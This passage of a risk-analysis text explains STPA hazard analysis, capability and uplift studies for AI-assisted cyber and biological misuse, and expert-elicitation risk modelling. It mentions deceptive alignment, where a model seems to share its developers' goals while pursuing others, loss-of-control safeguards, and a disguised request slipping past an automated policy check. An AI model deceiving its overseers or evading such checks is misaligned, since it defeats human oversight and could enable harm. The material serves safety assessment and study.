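This differs from the lost update already in the log, which is a fault. A more reliable radio network would make lost updates rarer, but it would not fix a record that is four minutes old by design. Updating the record every minute would shorten the dangerous period without removing it. Inverting the unsafe control action gives a better requirement: the interlock must block a stretch before a crew sets out for it and keep it blocked until the crew reports clear. The crew would then ask for the block on B while still on A.

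Loss scenarios also cover safe control actions that don't have their intended effect. For example, the dispatcher may approve an order to open the switch, and the switch may open, but the line is still live. An analyst who asks how that could happen would find that the customer's generator could be powering the line. Analysts also consider how a controller's rules could become inadequate over time, as when crews who rely on the interlock stop earthing the line.

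### One procedure for both stages

STPA covers hazard identification and pathway analysis in a single procedure. It lists losses, system-level hazards and unsafe control actions, and uses loss scenarios to explain how they come about. Leveson and Thomas number every item and link it to the one above, so a reviewer can trace the links from a five-minute update interval to a worker's death.

The links also help check the list of hazards. If an unsafe control action leads to none of them, a hazard is probably missing. In the switching system, tracing a pathway produced a new entry for the log, "crew-location record correct to specification but older than the crew's last move". A team that had closed its log before tracing pathways could not have added this entry.

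STPA describes the pathway in detail only up to the system-level hazard. An event tree makes it easier to show what happens after the line goes live and how often a worker survives.

### What analysts have found in AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, asked whether STPA needs major changes before anyone can use it on AI. They applied it to three systems:

- a Dutch model that warns doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies;
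- a Canadian system that learns to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, without a human in the loop;
- text-to-image models that artists use to plan videos.

The researchers drew nine control diagrams, which covered the people who collect data and build models as well as the finished products. They found that the steps of STPA worked for AI systems with a few adaptations, and they wrote a guideline called PHASE that explains the adapted method to people with no training in system safety.

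Many of the problems found with STPA were organisational. Developers often train a model on data that a different group collected at a different time, and the two groups exchange no feedback. The analyst who sets safety requirements for a text-to-image dataset may not have time to review the dataset before launch. In the sepsis project, the data team could choose input variables that reflect doctors' suspicion of an infection. The system is meant to warn before anyone suspects an infection, so a model that relied on those variables could score well in tests and still warn too late to help.

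The sepsis case also shows why the control structure matters. An alert that doctors may ignore gives them one more piece of information, whereas an alert that the hospital requires them to use constrains their decisions. A false alarm could therefore hurt a baby in different ways under the two policies, even with the same model and the same accuracy.

Only two of the 14 losses that Rismani and colleagues listed involve death or injury. The others include lost privacy, lost time and, for the artists, lost creativity. Their study is good evidence that STPA can be used on AI products and that it directs attention to the people around the model. It is weaker evidence that STPA finds more than other methods do, because they did not run another method on the same three systems. The lead author carried out all the analyses, and four graduate students tested the draft guideline.

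Rismani also led an earlier study, *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applied STPA and FMEA to text-to-image development. The study found failures and hazards along the development pipeline with both methods, even without detailed information about the model. This is encouraging for outside reviewers, who can seldom inspect a model but may be able to find out who approves a dataset and what happens to user complaints.

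The model itself is harder to fit into STPA. *RL-STPA* (2026) notes that the method's steps clearly match the engineered components of a traditional system, but analysts must reinterpret them when the controller is a trained neural network. Rismani and colleagues ran into a related difficulty, because STPA draws the system boundary around what the designers can control, and developers choose a model's architecture and training data but don't control what it learns.

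STPA has only recently been applied to the most capable models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes the constraint that safeguards must always match the actual capabilities and autonomy of the model in use. If they stop matching, the organisation must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. A company could violate the constraint by putting a much more capable model behind last year's filter, even if both worked exactly as specified, which would be the same sort of accident as the five-minute record.

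### Help from language models

Hong and colleagues, who generated over a thousand hazards for a hiking chatbot, also used GPT-4o in the later steps of STPA. The existing chatbot had hardly any controllers to analyse, so they used the model to suggest some. It produced 10 to 15 possible designs for each hazard. They then chose three hazards to pursue.

One entry, the lack of a central monitoring dashboard, seemed too generic to be of much use. It became more useful when Hong and colleagues added a dashboard to the control structure and looked for unsafe control actions. Nothing in their first design ensured that an operator would check the dashboard regularly, notice a problem, or keep checking after too many notifications. They concluded that the design needed automatic alerts, a process for removing false alarms, and somebody to check in with the operator every month, none of which was apparent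 from the original entry.

They warn that developers may rely too heavily on the language model, and that those without safety training may produce a more superficial analysis. The software around the model can also introduce problems that a better model would not remove. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that carries out STPA, and finds that the tool could email a report before validation errors are resolved, or that somebody could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description.

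### Do hardware methods suit AI?

Khlaaf's objection to FMEA, that software does not fail at random as hardware does, also applies to fault trees. Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures. Machine learning adds to the problem because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf also argues that a system that works as its designers intended is not necessarily safe, since the intended function can itself cause harm. Khlaaf calls for additional techniques, such as STPA or safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), to address behaviour that emerges from interactions.

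Touzet and colleagues adapt the older methods instead. In their FMEA example, the component is the training meant to align a model with its developers' wishes. The failure mode is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. The cause is training that rewards outputs which trick human reviewers. Touzet and colleagues rate the failure's severity as catastrophic, its occurrence as low and its chance of detection as extremely low.

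The row records a serious hazard and a plausible cause, both worth logging. But its ratings are not measured failure rates, and it leaves out who might notice the deception or what they could do about it. Drawing a control structure would at least lead an analyst to ask those questions, and Touzet and colleagues include STPA among their methods for this sort of reason. In their example, an automated policy check approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol while the human override is delayed. They give the loss scenario as a malicious actor obtaining instructions for a new pathogen. For Leveson and Thomas, a loss scenario must also explain why the check approved the request and why the override was late.

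The two sides are closer than they first appear. Khlaaf accepts fault trees and FMEA for control and instrumentation equipment, within a wider framework, and Touzet and colleagues do not propose relying on either method alone. They differ mainly in that Touzet and colleagues want numerical estimates for as many steps as possible, while Khlaaf doubts that anyone can yet quantify the failures of AI systems as engineers do for instruments.

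The out-of-date record supports Khlaaf's view on how to *find* hazards, since a search for broken components would miss it. But once someone has found the problem, a fault tree can represent it as a single event that feeds into the branches for the agent, the dispatcher and the interlock.

### Effort and dependence on the analyst

Leveson and Thomas report that STPA finds more than the traditional methods and costs much less, but they developed it and teach it. Hong and colleagues call it labour-intensive and poorly suited to rapid software development, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes its cost, rather than its value, as the main constraint on its use. These accounts are compatible, because an aircraft manufacturer that already pays for large fault trees may save money with STPA, while a software company that does no hazard analysis will find it expensive.

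Learning STPA also takes time. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) says that a tutorial of under five and a half hours gives only superficial results, while proper training takes about 40 hours, after which people must meet 25 criteria on a real system.

The result also depends on who does the analysis. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, a dissertation that predates the handbook, Thomas found that people had been applying STPA without a rigorous procedure. The handbook supplies much more structure, and Leveson and Thomas describe its four kinds of unsafe control action as provably complete, but the analyst still has to think of the contexts in which a control action would be unsafe. For example, STPA prompts the analyst to ask whether feedback could arrive late, but only someone who knows the crews can say that they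 walk to the next stretch in three minutes.

STPA also depends on analysts' values. Rismani and colleagues point out that analysts' views affect the final analysis, and they call for industry standards for what makes an analysis good. An analyst who left L2 off the list of losses would produce a tidy, well-linked study of the switching system that never mentioned customers on medical equipment.

### No probabilities

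STPA does not estimate likelihoods, and its developers defend this. Early in a project there is no detailed design to calculate them from, and past data help little if the system is new. Leveson and Thomas say that teams on real projects often dismiss hazards as extremely unlikely when STPA has found plausible ways for them to occur. They also mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

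This is a good reason not to delete a hazard because of a guess, but an operator with a limited budget still has to decide what to fix first. With STPA, the operator can rank the results by the losses they lead to. In the switching system, most of the serious scenarios lead to the same loss, a worker's death, so the ranking hardly separates them. The operator would have to estimate the likelihood of each scenario by other means.

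### Beyond the organisation's control

Restricting the analysis to what designers can control keeps it practical, since they can act on every finding. It also leaves out much of what worries people about general-purpose models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor use, refuse requests and close accounts, and each of these is a control action to analyse. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), anybody can run a copy, and the company has no control action that affects that copy.

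STPA can also be applied to a whole regulated industry. The handbook includes a control structure for one, and a regulator could use such a structure to look for missing reports from developers. But STPA describes every relationship as control and feedback, and Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that this captures collaborative decisions and social influence poorly. Rumours spreading among a chatbot's users, for example, have no obvious controller.

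Some purely physical interactions are also hard to see. Leveson and Thomas note that a control structure does not usually show how close components are to each other or how a fire might spread between them. A control structure for Browns Ferry would probably not have shown that the cooling systems' cables ran side by side.

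## What capability tests show about a pathway

Some steps in a causal pathway depend on what an AI model can do. Capability tests are the main source of evidence about those steps, but each test usually covers only one. An analyst who treats a test result as a measure of the whole pathway can greatly overestimate or underestimate the danger.

### One step, under test conditions

Suppose the electricity company gives the switching agent 1,000 repair requests, each with an accurate crew-location record, and the agent drafts a safe order for 998 of them. This is good evidence of how often the agent makes mistakes when its information is correct. Because none of the records were outdated, the test provides no evidence about the pathway in which the record is four minutes old, where even an agent with a perfect score would draft the order that kills the worker.

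A test result is often a lower bound on a dangerous ability, because a model that fails may only have lacked time or good tools. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind allowed a model 30 commands per hacking challenge, a limit that real attackers don't have. Scores can also be too high, for instance if the answers were in the model's training data. The researchers guarded against this by using challenges that the supplier had never published.

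Even when a test score is a true lower bound on what a model can do, it is not a lower bound on what a person can do with the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave the same molecular biology questions to language models and to novices who could consult language models. The models scored 49% on their own, and the novices scored 25%. A model's high score can therefore overstate how much it would help someone.

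A capability test also leaves out most of a misuse pathway:

- Who would use the capability. The people in a test are employees or paid volunteers, so the result contains no information about how many people want to do harm.
- Access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released in two forms. Anybody can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A test of the underlying model gives one score for both.
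- The other steps. An attacker may also need money, equipment, accomplices and several months without being noticed.
- Defences. A test computer seldom has a security team watching it.
- The scale of harm. Breaking into one server could expose a list of email addresses or shut down a hospital.

### Bottlenecks in cyberattacks

Rodriguez and colleagues tried to connect test scores to whole attacks. They started with more than 12,000 real attempts to get AI's help with cyberattacks, such as requests to research a target. These attempts did not necessarily lead to successful attacks. The researchers used them, along with records of past incidents, to choose seven common types of attack, including phishing and malware.

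To find out which stages of an attack are hard, ten security experts at Google estimated what it would take a Google expert of median skill, working without AI, to repeat parts of thirteen major attacks from 2010 onwards. The researchers converted the estimated working days into money and defined a bottleneck as any stage that needs at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of resources | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
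|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19.2% | 7 |
| Weaponization | Builds the malicious software | 35.9% | 9 |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 8.3% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to break in | 9.8% | 4 |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 3.2% | 2 |
| Command and control | Directs the software from outside | 6.4% | 3 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 17.6% | 5 |

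These shares limit how much a single capability can matter. If a stage takes a share *s* of the resources and AI makes that stage *k* times cheaper, the whole attack costs this fraction of what it did before:

$$1-s\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

Making weaponization ten times cheaper lowers the cost of the attack to about 68% of what it was. Making it free would lower the cost only to 64%, because the attacker would still have to pay for everything else. Making installation ten times cheaper lowers the cost only to 97%.

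The researchers then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, on 50 challenges related to the bottlenecks. It solved 11. It did best at avoiding detection and attribution, with a 40% success rate. They consider these skills mainly relevant to installation and to command and control, two stages that together take less than a tenth of the resources. It succeeded at exploiting flaws about 6% of the time. The scores are long out of date, because Anthropic's models alone have gone through several generations since, with large gains in cybersecurity. But the method still works for a new model, and it can show that a striking score is for a stage that takes few resources.

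The 10% rule depends on how the analyst divides the attack. A stage that accounts for 16% of the cost counts as a bottleneck, but if the analyst splits it into two stages of 8%, neither does. Cost is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Hiding from a security team may take an expert only two days, but a beginner who can't do it will get caught, so help with this low-cost stage could decide whether the beginner's attack succeeds.

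Suppose AI makes one step in a pathway, finding software flaws, much easier. People find 50,000 flaws in one year and, with AI's help, 100,000 in the next. If attackers exploit 2% of them in both years, the number of exploited flaws doubles from 1,000 to 2,000.

Although the percentage would stay the same, the number of exploited flaws would double, from 1,000 to 2,000. The increase in damage could be larger or smaller, since one exploited flaw may affect a single company and another may affect thousands. Defenders also use AI to find flaws so that they can fix them. In a pathway, such figures would be evidence for the steps "somebody finds a flaw" and "an attacker uses it", and later steps would need their own evidence.

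### Novices with and without AI help

Biology has no comparable record of attacks, so researchers use experiments to measure uplift. Uplift is how much AI help raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is usually a similar person with internet access but no AI.

In a computer-based study, Zhang and colleagues compared novices working with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems relevant to misuse. Of the 57 participants, ten without a science background alternated between the two conditions, and the researchers assigned each of the other 47 to one. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. The AI models dated from mid-2025.

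AI had a large effect on the novices' accuracy, raising it from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. On three of the four problem sets with expert results, novices with AI beat experts without it. On one of the eight sets, AI made no clear difference, possibly because everybody had received the key scientific paper at the start.

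A trial in a real laboratory gave a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of summer 2025, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

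This is weak evidence that AI did not help, because so few people in either group succeeded. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

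The partial results favour AI slightly. Participants with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate points the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

One popular explanation was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this against the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. They looked at one task in which participants had to choose the right materials and method, which needs only a computer, before doing any work by hand.

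Only 29 people in the AI group used a combination of materials that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate for the manual work was as high as 41%. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, which gave a rate of 21% and made the manual work look like the main obstacle. Many of those 56 had ordered both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones.

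Much of the failure thus occurred at an earlier step, where the models often gave bad advice. The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people who ordered materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose badly may also have been clumsier in the laboratory. Even so, the trial is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

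Studies of written plans can involve more people because nobody has to work in a laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amazon study in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had only a search engine, some had an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then used it to revise the plan. Experts scored each stage of each plan without knowing how the participant had produced it.

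Across the four areas, experts rated the model's instruction as good as an expert teacher's in 19% to 69% of cases. The researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks, so good instruction did not reliably lead to better plans than people could write with a search engine. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are expert opinions about what would have worked.

The choice of baseline can change what a result means. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The result does not support that conclusion, because the two groups would also have produced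 similar plans if both models had helped a great deal. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 is a reasonable way to test whether releasing Beam makes matters worse than they already are, but only a comparison with a group without AI could show how much either model helps.

### What newer models' system cards add

Laboratory trials are slow. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the trial with 153 novices took a team of four more than a year, though its cost of $1.9 million was comparable to that of leading biology benchmarks. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial every six months, and adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials over- or underestimate effects in the real world. For the newest models, analysts mostly have to rely on system cards, the reports on test results that developers publish with a model.

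Anthropic's system cards use two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model passes the first if it could meaningfully help somebody with basic technical training make a known weapon. It passes the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had passed only the first, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported the same judgment for Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

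These judgements concern a different pathway from the novice trials. As MCNAIR point out in an outside review of the September decision, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic training, so its assessment now focuses on whether a model can replace or speed up experts.

The card for Mythos 5.2, from November, includes an exercise with such people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for two harmless stand-in projects, one of them involving viruses that infect bacteria. In each project, at least 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at identifying which ideas were new and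 which technical details mattered.

An analyst should assign these findings to separate steps in the pathway. The exercise suggests that the model saves experts a lot of time on reading and calculation, but that choosing a workable idea is still a barrier. However, participants and graders estimated the time savings, and people are not always good at judging how long they would have taken without help.

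### Attaching each test to a step

The simplest way to avoid reading too much into a test is to write the pathway down first and then place each result beside the step it concerns. Here is a coarse version for a novice who wants to cause an outbreak with a model's help:

| Step | Evidence from tests | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody wants to cause an outbreak | None | Capability tests cannot supply any |
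| They get a model to help | About 90% of AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards | Mid-2025 models |
| They make a workable plan | Gupta and colleagues confirmed no material uplift in biology | Expert opinion of written plans |
| They obtain materials and a place to work | No practical evidence | The laboratory trial provided both |
| They complete the individual laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, for the core tasks | Few successes; mid-2025 models |
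| They combine the tasks and release a pathogen | None | The trial kept the tasks separate |
| Public health measures fail to contain it | None | Depends on the pathogen and the country |

Each entry needs to include the model's date, the baseline, and a description of the users, because all three affect what the result means. A result for one group of users should not be entered in the row for another. The *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* review suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

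Three of the seven rows have no evidence from tests, and a fourth has none from practice. Leaving these rows out would suggest that the tests had covered the whole pathway. Giving them a low probability would also mislead, since nobody has shown that the steps are difficult. Writing "none" is more accurate, and the analyst can then look for other evidence, such as police records for the first step or outbreak histories for the last.

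In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found fivefold uplift. The estimated risk rises less than fivefold because a person who succeeds in the laboratory still has to complete every other step, and because some outbreaks would not involve novices using AI. For example, if novices accounted for a quarter of the original likelihood, and that part rose fivefold while the rest stayed the same, the total would double. Turning test scores into probabilities takes more care than this simple calculation.

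### Thresholds in place of pathways

Many developers base their safeguards on capability thresholds, which raises the question of whether anybody needs the rest of the pathway.

Touzet and colleagues argue that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves, and that an analysis based only on capabilities often misses how attackers behave, which targets they choose and exactly how the harm would occur. They also criticize developers for tending to quantify whatever they can measure instead of starting with the steps that matter most. The cyberattack study supports this criticism, because the tested model did best at skills tied to two of the stages that require the fewest resources.

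The case for thresholds is mainly practical, since a developer can measure performance before release and set the threshold in advance. Gupta and colleagues set theirs in advance, requiring a gain that was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring range. They argue that setting criteria before collecting data prevents people from explaining away an unwelcome result. When the radiological results crossed the threshold, Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filters, and repeat tests no longer showed uplift above the threshold.

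Developers can also apply thresholds cautiously. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, even though it judged that the model had not passed the second threshold. Applying safeguards before being sure they are needed gives a developer some protection against tests that understate a model's abilities.

In practice, thresholds are less exact than this suggests. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not passed the second biology threshold, but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have counted as passing. Without that score, deciding whether a model has passed takes judgement as well as test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated version of that threshold. A developer can have good reasons to revise a threshold, but each revision weakens the argument that it was fixed in advance.

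A more serious problem is that a threshold for each capability can miss a combination of small improvements. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a developer adds safeguards only if a model doubles a novice's chance of completing any one of them. A new model raises the chance by half at every step, given success at the earlier ones. No step reaches the threshold, but the chance of completing the whole attack rises by a factor of

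$$1.5^5\approx 7.6$$

The danger can also grow while the model's test score stays the same. The same capability can do more harm if somebody steals the model's weights or a hospital cancels its security contract.

Thresholds are therefore a poor substitute for pathway analysis, but they are useful as warnings within it. The developer would name the step that each threshold protects and say what happens when a model crosses it. For example, if novices with a new model complete the laboratory tasks twice as often as novices without one, analysts stop counting the difficulty of that work as a barrier and check whether the remaining barriers are enough. Some developers are moving in this direction. Anthropic's risk report sets out specific pathways for harm from misaligned models and assesses each one. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of one of its system cards, the company's revised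 policy puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk.

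## Estimating how likely and how severe a pathway is

An operator deciding what to fix first needs to know how often a pathway might lead to harm and how bad the harm would be. Engineers can count how often an interlock fails, but there is little to count for most pathways involving advanced AI, so analysts ask experts for their judgement and combine the answers. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published a six-step method for doing this. The analysts choose scenarios, build a model of each, estimate the risk without AI, pick indicators of what AI can do, estimate how much risk AI adds, and combine the results.

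### From 560 scenarios to nine

The method describes a cyberattack by its actor, its target and its vector (the type of attack). Five levels of attacker (from hobbyists to the most capable states), 16 critical sectors and seven types of attack give 560 combinations, far too many to model in detail. Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They favoured attacks that had been common and removed unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates, and attacks in which they expected AI to make little difference.

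Each of these rules can leave out a pathway. The team concedes that its selection favours historically common scenarios and could miss, for example, an AI agent that attacks self-driving vehicles with a new kind of computer worm. It argues that such novel attacks probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This argument is reasonable for ransomware, which criminals use every day, but less reasonable for a rare catastrophe.

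The realism rule is harder to defend. The team dropped hobbyist attacks on critical infrastructure because hobbyists generally cannot carry them out, but AI might make such attacks possible. Multiplying the existing risk would not show this change, because the starting figure is zero if no hobbyist attacks power stations today. This combination of attacker and target should stay in the hazard log, marked as not estimated.

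### Four factors and a baseline

For each scenario, the expected harm in a year is the product of four factors:

$$\text{actors}\times\text{attempts per actor}\times P(\text{success})\times\text{damage per success}$$

Suppose 100 criminal gangs each attempt 20 ransomware attacks a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises the number of gangs and the damage per success by 20%, and the attempts per gang and the success rate by 50%, the expected damage more than triples to $162 million a year because the four increases multiply.

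The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of completing each step. The team divided each attack into steps using the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, and included a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. Experts then estimated the chance of completing each step, assuming the attacker had completed the one before.

Some steps can be completed in more than one way. If an attacker can try two independent methods, with success rates of 50% and 40%, at least one will work 70% of the time. But sometimes a first attempt would alert the victim and rule out a second. For example, an attacker might have to choose between smuggling out data through disguised network traffic and using an insider with a USB stick. With only one attempt, the chance of success is at most 50%. The team also left out a "leak" term, which would allow for methods that nobody had listed,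 so they effectively gave Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category a probability of zero.

The baseline is the risk when attackers get no significant help from AI. The team estimated it from past incidents, police and government reports, and security companies' data. These sources have large gaps because attackers publish little about their failures and victims often keep quiet. An expert therefore reviewed each baseline model.

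Murray and colleagues tested this kind of review once. They changed three of twelve probabilities for a ransomware attack, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent all twelve to a cybersecurity expert. He knew some values might be false, but not which ones, and he objected to all three that had been changed. For example, the team had raised the chance of running malicious code on the victim's computers from 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%.

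This result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer who had been warned. If he had picked values at random, he would have had a 1 in 220 chance of finding all three false ones with three picks, and a 1 in 11 chance with six. The published log covers only the three false values, so readers cannot tell how many genuine ones he also questioned. The test also can't show that the original estimates were right, since the reviewer and the team could share a mistaken belief.

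### From benchmark scores to uplift

To estimate what AI adds, the team considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks as indicators of a model's ability and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Neither tests social engineering (tricking people), which several of the nine scenarios depend on.

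The experts considered a series of increasingly difficult tasks from each benchmark. For each task, they estimated how likely a gang would be to complete a given step of the attack if that task were the hardest its model could reliably solve. The team can then use these answers to convert a new model's score into a risk estimate without asking the experts again.

The team collected the answers with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first studies the problem and makes estimates alone. The group then discusses the differences but doesn't have to reach agreement. Each expert makes a second estimate privately, and the organisers combine the second estimates.

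For every quantity, an expert gives a three-point estimate, which consists of the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess. The expert also says how likely the true value is to lie between the lowest and highest values. A range of 5% to 40% conveys more uncertainty if the expert is 60% sure of it than if the expert is 95% sure.

Collecting expert estimates is slow. One ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. The team approached 43 experts, and the nine who took part covered only that scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different cybersecurity experts.

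The study's calculations from October 2025 used the leading scores at the time, which were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Models have gone through several generations since then, so these scores no longer describe the state of the art. The study also estimated the risk from a model that could solve every task on both benchmarks. By late 2026, that estimate is probably the better guide, at least for Cybench, where the leading score was already above half. But once the best models solve every task on a benchmark, its scores cannot be used to estimate how much more risk a stronger model would add.

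### Combining uncertain estimates

The last step is to combine the estimates without losing the uncertainty. Multiplying the best guesses would give a single number that doesn't show how unsure the experts were, and it would usually be the wrong average.

The switching system shows why. With two bad orders a year, the best guesses for its three barriers gave 0.002 deaths a year. Suppose experts now add the lowest and highest values they consider plausible:

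| Failure | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher misses the bad order | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.142 |
| Interlock fails to block it | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.068 |
| Crew has no local earth in place | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.233 |

The averages come from the PERT distribution, a curve that analysts often fit to three-point estimates. For a lowest value *a*, a best guess *m* and a highest value *b*, its average is

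$$\mu=\frac{a+4m+b}{6}$$

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value for each failure, favoring values near the best guess, and multiplies the values. It repeats this thousands of times and records the results. Here the average is about 0.0045 deaths a year, more than twice the original estimate, because each barrier could be much worse than the best guess but only slightly better. Roughly nine in ten results fall between 0.001 and 0.01 deaths a year, or between one death in 1,000 years and one in 100.

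More runs would make these figures more stable but would not improve the experts' guesses. The simulation also treats the three barriers as independent, but they are not if the crew-location record is wrong. In the cyber study, the computer drew all the values in a run from the same expert, so if one person was pessimistic about several factors, those estimates stayed together.

Rare disasters can also lead experts to underestimate the average harm. Murray and colleagues asked experts how uncertain they were about the average, which doesn't describe how much individual attacks vary. Suppose 999 attacks in 1,000 cost $1 million each, and the other costs $10 billion. The average is about $11 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack would estimate $1 million, missing more than 90% of the average. The team expects its method to underestimate such risks and recommends modelling extreme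 cases separately.

### What the cyber study found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a model that could solve both benchmarks. The largest increase with late-2025 AI was in phishing by hobbyists, because the estimators thought models could already write personalised emails and gather information about victims.

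The estimated risk fell in two scenarios, espionage by top-level state attackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. The estimators expected AI tools to mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall probably came from the language model giving narrower ranges than the baseline. Suppose the baseline's best guess for the number of attackers is 100, with a range of 50 to 400, which gives an average of 142. If the language model then estimates 110 with AI, but with a range of only 80 to 140, the average is 110. The average falls by 22% even though the best guess rises by 10%. The team saw this kind of narrowing in its results.

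How much each of the four factors contributed to the increases varied by scenario. In some, AI mainly attracted more attackers, while in others it mainly made attacks more successful or more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest influence, partly because more attempts draw more police attention.

AI helped attackers most with breaking in, running malicious code, and causing the final damage. The detailed results also include moving between computers on the victim's network and gaining administrator rights. The pattern varied so much between scenarios that defenders should not treat these five steps as a general list of priorities.

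The team could compare the language model's estimates with experts' estimates in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's. If the model's estimates were similarly low in the other eight scenarios, the results for those scenarios are too low.

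The language model also made some logical errors. It sometimes estimated less uplift from a model that could solve a harder task, even though that model could also solve all the easier ones. Some experts made odd errors too. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability.

The experts were very uncertain. A minority of very bad outcomes pulled their average estimate above the middle half of the simulated results. Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the benchmark tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the results more useful for comparing scenarios, but even those comparisons depend mostly on a language model that nobody has checked against real attacks.

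### Bands instead of exact numbers

In Wisakanto and colleagues' method, assessors place each pathway in one of six severity levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, with reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. They also choose a likelihood level, which is a range of odds. The levels are coarse, on the scale of orders of magnitude, because exact probabilities for unprecedented events would imply more knowledge than anyone has.

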